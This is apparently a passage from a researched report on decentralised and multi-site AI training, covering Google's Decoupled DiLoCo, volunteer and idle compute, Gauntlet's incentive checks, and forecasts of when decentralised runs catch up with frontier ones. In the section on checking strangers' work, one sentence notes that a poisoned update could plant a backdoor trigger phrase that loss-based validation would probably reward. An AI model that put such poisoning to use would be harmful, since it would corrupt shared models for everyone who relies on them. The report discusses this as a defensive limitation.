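Epoch therefore expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they try a design like its 23-site one. For clusters above 10 gigawatts, it thinks they would prefer several sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each. The gigawatt sites built and planned since then fit its forecast that large campuses would come first. If the grid does stop single campuses from growing, the fibre to link several sites would cost very little.

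### Training that doesn't wait

Epoch's design keeps all sites synchronised, so a failure at one can delay the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this dependence between sites. It builds on DiLoCo, in which nodes train independently for many steps between synchronisations.

The method divides the chips into "learners", each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training text. A central program, the "syncer", keeps the shared version. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners synchronise the model in fragments and keep training while they do so. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* splits the model into 24 fragments of similar size and synchronises one at each step. The syncer collects that fragment from the learners that are ready, combines their changes and sends the result back.

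In most of Google's experiments, the syncer needed only one learner to report before it could go ahead, but it used any spare time to wait briefly for others. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's TPU chips, waiting for all eight left the chips doing useful work only 84% of the time. Going ahead after the first report raised that to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the short wait kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0%.

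Learners that have done more work count for more. A learner's weight is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps),

counted since it last received that fragment. If one learner takes half as many steps as another, with batches of the same size, it gets half the weight. If it takes the same number of steps but has lost half its chips, and so processes half as much text in each, it gets a quarter. The second factor penalises small batches because they give noisier updates.

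Plain averaging would also shrink the learners' changes. They point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of 16 equally large changes is only about a quarter as large as each one. To correct for this, the syncer averages the sizes and directions separately for most of the model, then combines them.

### Failures among 2.4 million chips

The main benefit of splitting a run into separate learners may be reliability rather than the ability to train across long distances. Google simulated a run on 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 13 seconds. Ordinary training has to stop each time. "Elastic" training can continue without the broken chips, but it first pauses for tens of seconds to reorganise. With 16 separate learners, only the learner with the failed chip has to pause.

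The table shows the simulated share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, going from one elastic learner to 16 more than doubles the useful work. The gain depends on the comparison used and on the failure rate, which Google chose arbitrarily and calls aggressive. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%, the figure for training that isn't elastic. Compared with elastic training, which Google already uses, the improvement at that size is from 58% to 88%.

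Google ran these tests on thousands of chips, not millions, and shrank the batches to imitate the simulated failures. The next table compares average benchmark scores for real models trained without failures, using either eight learners or ordinary data parallelism.

| Model | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, eight learners | Images, ordinary | Images, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
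| 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 69.8% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4% | 67.9% | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The differences are small, some positive and some negative. Adding failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips hardly changed the 5-billion-parameter model's scores (69.8% on text and 58.6% on images).

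There is less evidence for 16 learners, the number behind the 86% figure. Google tested them only on a model with 2 billion parameters and little training text, where the image average was 33.6%, compared with 37.6% for eight learners. The gap may close in larger models, as it has in other DiLoCo experiments. But the biggest run in the table used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 17,000 times less than Grok 4, so it is still unknown how the method would behave at the frontier.

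### Across regions and across the world

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four US regions, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second (Gbps). Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over a similar network. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve far more bandwidth. The scattered learners also trained at about the same speed as learners in a single data centre, which is the more useful result.

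In November 2026 the company Core Automation described a run over a much longer distance in *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*. It trained a model of about 32 billion parameters on two sites about 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25 Gbps link. A signal needs at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. Bandwidth is the larger obstacle, since sending one 16-bit number for every parameter would take about 20 seconds. Doing this after every five-second batch would slow training severely, but doing it once every ten minutes would add little time.

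With Google's method, Epoch's 10-gigawatt design might need only one pair of fibres instead of about 120. In Google's simulations, eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model with five-second steps needed 0.17 Gbps to keep their chips computing 95% of the time, if they sent their changes as 4-bit numbers. If the requirement grows in proportion to the model, Epoch's 72 trillion parameters and 23 sites would need nearly 3 terabits per second, which one pair could carry. Epoch's design uses more fibre partly because it assumes no overlap between training and communication. The money saved would be trivial next to the cost of the chips, but a company could probably lease an existing pair and avoid years of permits for a 4,800-kilometre trench.

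Training methods that need little bandwidth also let a company use its own idle chips. In one experiment, Google started with four learners and added up to 12 more for part of the run, to simulate chips becoming free every night. This cut training time by 38% with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary data parallelism cut it by only 20%, and with smaller additions it became slower, because every new group of chips interrupted the others.

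### The same methods in richer hands

Methods that let outsiders pool their machines are therefore useful to the largest companies too, and those companies can use them over faster connections. Covenant-72B's participants had upload limits of 110 megabits per second, while Core Automation's link was more than 200 times faster.

Using large sites also keeps the number of nodes low, which reduces the extra compute needed. By Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, 23 sites would need 1.8 times as much compute as one, while 10,000 small nodes would need six times as much. A company can avoid even the smaller increase by spending $410 million on fibre and synchronising after every batch, which would delay the run by at most a few days. Meta considers only methods of this kind for its long links, so that its research teams don't have to work out whether a problem comes from the model or the network.

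Memory widens the difference further. At 12 bytes per parameter, training Epoch's hypothetical model takes 864 terabytes of memory for each full copy. The smallest of the 23 sites has about 110,000 GPUs, so each GPU would hold 8 gigabytes. A Covenant participant with eight GPUs would have to fit 108 terabytes on each. Outsiders could train such a model only by splitting it between thousands of nodes, which would bring back the constant traffic of pipeline parallelism.

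Outsiders still gain more from these methods in one sense, because they could hardly train a large model without them, whereas a company can always pay for more fibre. But the methods also raise the most compute a company could use in one run. Epoch's 23 sites would supply 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

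## Could volunteers and idle machines supply enough compute?

Enough AI chips and graphics cards exist outside the largest companies to match Grok 4's training run, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The difficulty is persuading their owners to lend or rent them out for months. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run so far, had about 17 contributors at a time and used a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Folding@home and Bitcoin, two networks that did other kinds of work, have grown far larger.

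### Folding@home

Folding@home, a volunteer project founded in 2000, simulates how proteins move so that researchers can study diseases. At the start of 2020, about 30,000 devices ran its software. The project then began studying the coronavirus, and within about four months more than 4 million computers had joined (Strait, 2020). In April its computing power passed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*.

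Epoch AI uses the peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to estimate how much compute volunteers could supply for AI. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 40 times the training compute of Covenant-72B and roughly equal to that of GPT-4.

The peak is probably overstated by a factor of two. According to a post in the project's forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, the headline figure counts the operations an ordinary processor would need to do the graphics cards' work. A table published by AnandTech for 25 March 2020 shows 1.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by that measure, but only 0.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s actually performed. If the same ratio held at the peak, 100 days at the corrected rate would give about 10²⁵ FLOP.

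Protein simulation is also much easier to split among many computers than training is. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* describes how Folding@home's researchers divide a simulation into "work units" that run "completely independently of one another". A computer can therefore work at any hour and send its result days later. The project counted a machine as active if it had returned a work unit in the past 50 days.

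At the height of the project, results arrived at about 6 terabytes an hour, enough to strain its servers. That is about 30 kilobits per second for each of its roughly 436,000 active graphics cards. For Pluralis-8B, the run that split a model between many single cards, the developers allowed up to 40 megabits per second (Mbps) per machine just for the data passing between layers, more than a thousand times as much.

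### Bitcoin

Paying Bitcoin miners has attracted far more hardware than volunteering has. Epoch AI values Bitcoin mining equipment at about $30 billion, based on the network's total speed and one mining company's costs. At late-2025 prices, the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The mining machines are useless for training because they can do only the one calculation that Bitcoin needs. But the comparison shows how much people will invest in a network that no company owns if they expect a return.

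In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) put Bitcoin's average power consumption in 2022 at 17 gigawatts, about 70 times what Meta's planned purchase of 350,000 H100s would draw. Long, who works at Pluralis, took this as evidence that a decentralised network could assemble more computing power than any single company.

But mining equipment costs much less per gigawatt than AI servers. Epoch AI's figures imply that $30 billion of mining equipment draws about 14 gigawatts. Filling 14 gigawatts with AI servers, at a typical $44 billion per gigawatt, would cost more than $600 billion. Comparing in dollars is therefore more useful, because building a decentralised network would mean paying for chips as well as power. Long's comparison is also out of date, because by mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide.

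### Idle AI chips

A network could borrow existing chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware in late 2025. The largest data centre at the time had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction of the hardware could be idle for long periods, but doesn't estimate how much.

At 25% utilisation, about what recent decentralised runs achieved, an H100-equivalent does 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, 1% of the world's AI chips could do 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period, two thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4.

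Outsiders could get only part of the idle compute. Five companies own 71% of the total and can use their own spare chips, as Google has already tested. Everyone else owns about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. A project that borrowed 5% of those, or 230,000, for 100 days could in theory match Grok 4's training compute. But it would need more than 800 times as much hardware as Covenant-72B's usual 17 participants had, if each of their eight B200s counts as about two H100s. Strong demand for computing also leaves owners with less to lend.

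Universities and smaller firms also have underused chips, but these are awkward to combine. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes machines that sit behind different institutions' firewalls and run incompatible software, and no single operator controls them all. Somebody has to negotiate access with each institution before training can start.

### Home graphics cards

Pluralis-8B provides the best data on how much compute home computers could add. Its outside machines had an average peak speed of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and about 20% utilisation, so each did some 6 × 10¹³ useful operations per second. An H100 in a data centre does about seven times as many. The gap would be larger for home computers alone, because 45% of the outside machines had professional cards.

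A card running nonstop for 100 days at that speed does 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table shows how many cards different training runs would need if adding cards caused no loss of efficiency.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Cards running all day | Cards running 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 930 | 2,800 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 million | 2.9 million |
| About what one large cloud company could afford in 2026 | 10²⁸ | 19 million | 58 million |
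| Epoch AI's central projection for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 390 million | 1.2 billion |

A run the size of Grok 4 would therefore need more than twice as many cards as Folding@home had at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, all running at once. Epoch AI roughly estimates that spreading training across 10,000 nodes would take six times as much compute. If the same multiple applied here, the run would need nearly 6 million cards.

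Few home computers would qualify today. Pluralis required 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which held the optimiser's records. Each outside machine held about 0.9 billion parameters. At that rate, a single copy of a trillion-parameter model would occupy about 1,100 machines. The network would have to pass every piece of text through all of them and back, with a delay at each step.

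Upload speed is another obstacle. A typical home connection uploads about 60 Mbps, but Avraham and colleagues calculated that a machine might need 113 to 186 Mbps, depending on how precisely it sent its parameters. They set the minimum at 200 Mbps, after simulated machines with 50 or 100 Mbps more often failed to finish averaging their parameters with the others. Above that minimum, extra bandwidth didn't increase the work a machine did. Long delays did seem to matter, as machines with the slowest response times processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the fastest, although they also tended to have weaker cards.

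How long a computer stays switched on each day matters more than the table suggests. A machine joining Pluralis-8B usually started with an out-of-date copy of its layers. It received updates for 400 training steps, then ran another 100 practice steps before its work counted. At about 50 seconds a step, that took about seven hours. A computer switched on for eight hours a day would therefore contribute for only about one hour a day, unless the developers found a faster way to bring it up to date.

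Electricity is another cost. If a computer draws 600 watts while training, running it for eight hours a day over 100 days uses 480 kilowatt-hours, which costs $82 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million of these computers running 24 hours a day for the same period would use about $245 million of electricity and supply roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. A large company with 2026 hardware could do the same run for about $140 million, including the cost of its chips and buildings.

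### Why would people take part?

Folding@home's volunteers were helping fight a disease that threatened them and their families. It is harder to recruit volunteers to train a language model, particularly when companies already give away good ones. Pluralis-8B attracted 176 operators, which is encouraging for an experiment but far fewer than Folding@home had.

Payment could bring in more people if it at least covered their electricity. A home graphics card running eight hours a day for 100 days does 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and uses $82 of electricity. A large company could do the same work on its own hardware for about $49. At the price Macrocosmos paid to rent chips for its Orion-100B run, the work would cost about $750. Home computers might therefore save money for a small project that would otherwise rent chips, even though they can't compete with a large company's data centre. Start-ups already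 offer to pay gamers for the use of their idle PCs, but to run AI models rather than train them. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls the profitability of these schemes unproven.

A project can use a cryptocurrency to pay people before its model earns anything, as the Covenant-72B project did with TAO, but this works only while buyers want the token. That demand can fall quickly, as TAO's price did when the Covenant team left.

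Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from the model's income instead. No participant in its system has the whole model, so with further protection against copying, the network could charge for access and share the proceeds. This wouldn't work for Covenant-72B because anyone can download it for free. The plan depends on training a model that people will pay to use, and the first contributors would have to supply compute for a long time before they knew whether the model was good enough.

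### Checking strangers' work

Paying strangers gives them a reason to cheat. Someone could send random numbers, copy another participant's update, or register the same machine several times. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed Gauntlet, the system that Covenant-72B later used, to make honest work pay better. A "validator" tests an update by calculating

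LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

L is the loss, θ the model's current parameters, D a random sample of text and Δ the participant's update. The factor β makes the test step smaller than a normal training step, which gives steadier results. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after it, the score is 0.003. A harmful update raises the loss, so it gets a negative score.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the first training run, of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator could test only five participants per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested participants against each other and keeps a long-term rating for everyone, similar to a chess rating.

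To catch copying, the validator gives each participant different text to train on. An honest update should lower the loss more on that text than on other text. A running score moves towards 1 each time it does and towards −1 each time it doesn't. A copied update will pass about half the time, so a copier's score stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies the long-term rating by this score, which brings the copier's rating close to zero too.

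The validator also runs checks that need less compute on many more participants. Each participant sends a few parameters from its copy of the model so that the validator can see whether the copy is up to date. The validator cuts a participant's running score by a quarter if the update is late or badly formatted, or if the copy is more than about three steps out of sync. Five failures in a row would reduce the score to 24% of its starting value.

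Payment is proportional to the square of the gap between a participant's final score and the lowest score in the group, so someone twice as far above the lowest score earns four times as much. This encourages a person with ten graphics cards to combine them into one strong entry rather than register ten weak ones, but it favours owners of powerful servers over people with a single card at home.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant might cheat in a way the tests miss, or do damage with a single bad update before their rating falls. Giving every update the same overall size limits that damage. It would be harder to stop an update that improves predictions on ordinary text while also teaching the model to respond harmfully to one rare phrase, because a test based on average loss would probably reward it.

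Pluralis relies more on screening. A central service checks each machine's hardware, connection and software before admitting it, then issues a credential that other machines can verify. The operator can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Machines also remove themselves if they fail two of any three consecutive rounds of averaging. This prevents many problems but gives one company control over who takes part.

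Cruz recounts that Macrocosmos opened its first training network to the public in June 2025, planning to train a model with 15 billion parameters, and that overload and deliberate attacks brought the network down almost immediately. The team went back to a model a tenth of the size and spent most of a year on controlled experiments. When it ran Orion-100B, it rented all the machines itself.

### When would decentralised runs catch up?

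If the largest frontier run is G times the size of the largest decentralised one, and the two grow by factors of f and d a year, they meet after

t = ln(G) / ln(d/f) years.

Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience, one of the largest decentralised runs of 2025. If compute grows 20-fold a year for decentralised runs and fivefold for frontier runs, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes after 5.4 years. Epoch AI's estimate is five and a half years, or mid-2031.

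The date depends heavily on the growth rates. The table also shows what happens if decentralised training needs six times as much compute for the same result, and if frontier growth slows to 3.6-fold a year, as it might once companies stop making their training runs longer.

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Frontier grows 5-fold | The same, with sixfold efficiency loss | Frontier grows 3.6-fold | The same, with sixfold efficiency loss |
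|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 2031 | 2032 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 15-fold | 2032 | 2034 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 10-fold | 2036 | 2039 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 5-fold | Never | Never | 2048 | 2054 |

If decentralised training keeps growing 20-fold a year, a sixfold loss of efficiency delays its catching up with frontier training by only about a year. Halving the growth rate delays it by three to seven years. Growth in 2026 was much slower than either rate, and if that year's largest frontier run used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap has widened to about 2,700-fold. Even if 20-fold growth resumed immediately, decentralised training would not catch up until late 2032.

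Decentralised training probably can't keep growing for long enough to catch up with centralised training. In Epoch AI's scenario, both kinds of run would use about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the time they were equal in size. That is a thousand times the compute that Bitcoin's $30 billion would buy at late-2025 prices, and supplying it would take more than 5 billion of today's home graphics cards running for 100 days.

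Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, with Folding@home as the low case and Bitcoin as the high one. It says the current growth could therefore last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Growth could last three to six years only if the limits also rose about fivefold a year, which might happen if the networks' hardware improved and expanded as fast as the hardware used for frontier training. Either way, Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. If they did, rules that rely on large data centres being visible would become weaker.

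### Optimists and sceptics

Long argues that model quality matters more than training cost. If a decentralised network could assemble more computing power than any company, it could train the best model, and people would pay enough for that model to cover the cost of an inefficient training run. The network could grow gradually, with smaller groups first making useful specialised models, such as image generators, to attract more contributors.

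Long also expects savings on cooling, and on power from cheap sources too small for a data centre, such as landfill gas. These savings would have to be very large, because the home computer in the example above uses about ten times as much energy per useful operation as Colossus 2. Colossus 2 is more efficient partly because it has newer chips and can use 8-bit arithmetic.

Cruz's case depends on splitting the model between machines, so that people can join with a single card. Macrocosmos plans to add mixed hardware, interruptible machines, untrusted participants and finally home computers. It already has a small network for home machines, Train at Home, but Cruz says the network needs more work before it could train a large model at an acceptable speed.

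Sceptics doubt that ordinary computers can work together closely enough. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says that slow and unreliable connections make frontier training on such computers almost impossible, and that the problem grows because larger models require more data to be sent. Cruz remembers a leading researcher saying at a debate in San Francisco that pretraining this way was "like fighting gravity".

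Avraham and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about model size, because computation grows faster than network traffic as a model gets wider. This answers part of Erdil's objection, as long as each machine can hold a reasonable share of the model. If the model grows by spreading over more small machines, the delays between them add up again. In a later review, Epoch AI also expects that bandwidth won't limit decentralised training soon.

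The stronger objection is that few companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen do, even if they combine several sites. Better compression can make borrowed chips more useful, but it doesn't give those companies a reason to lend them.
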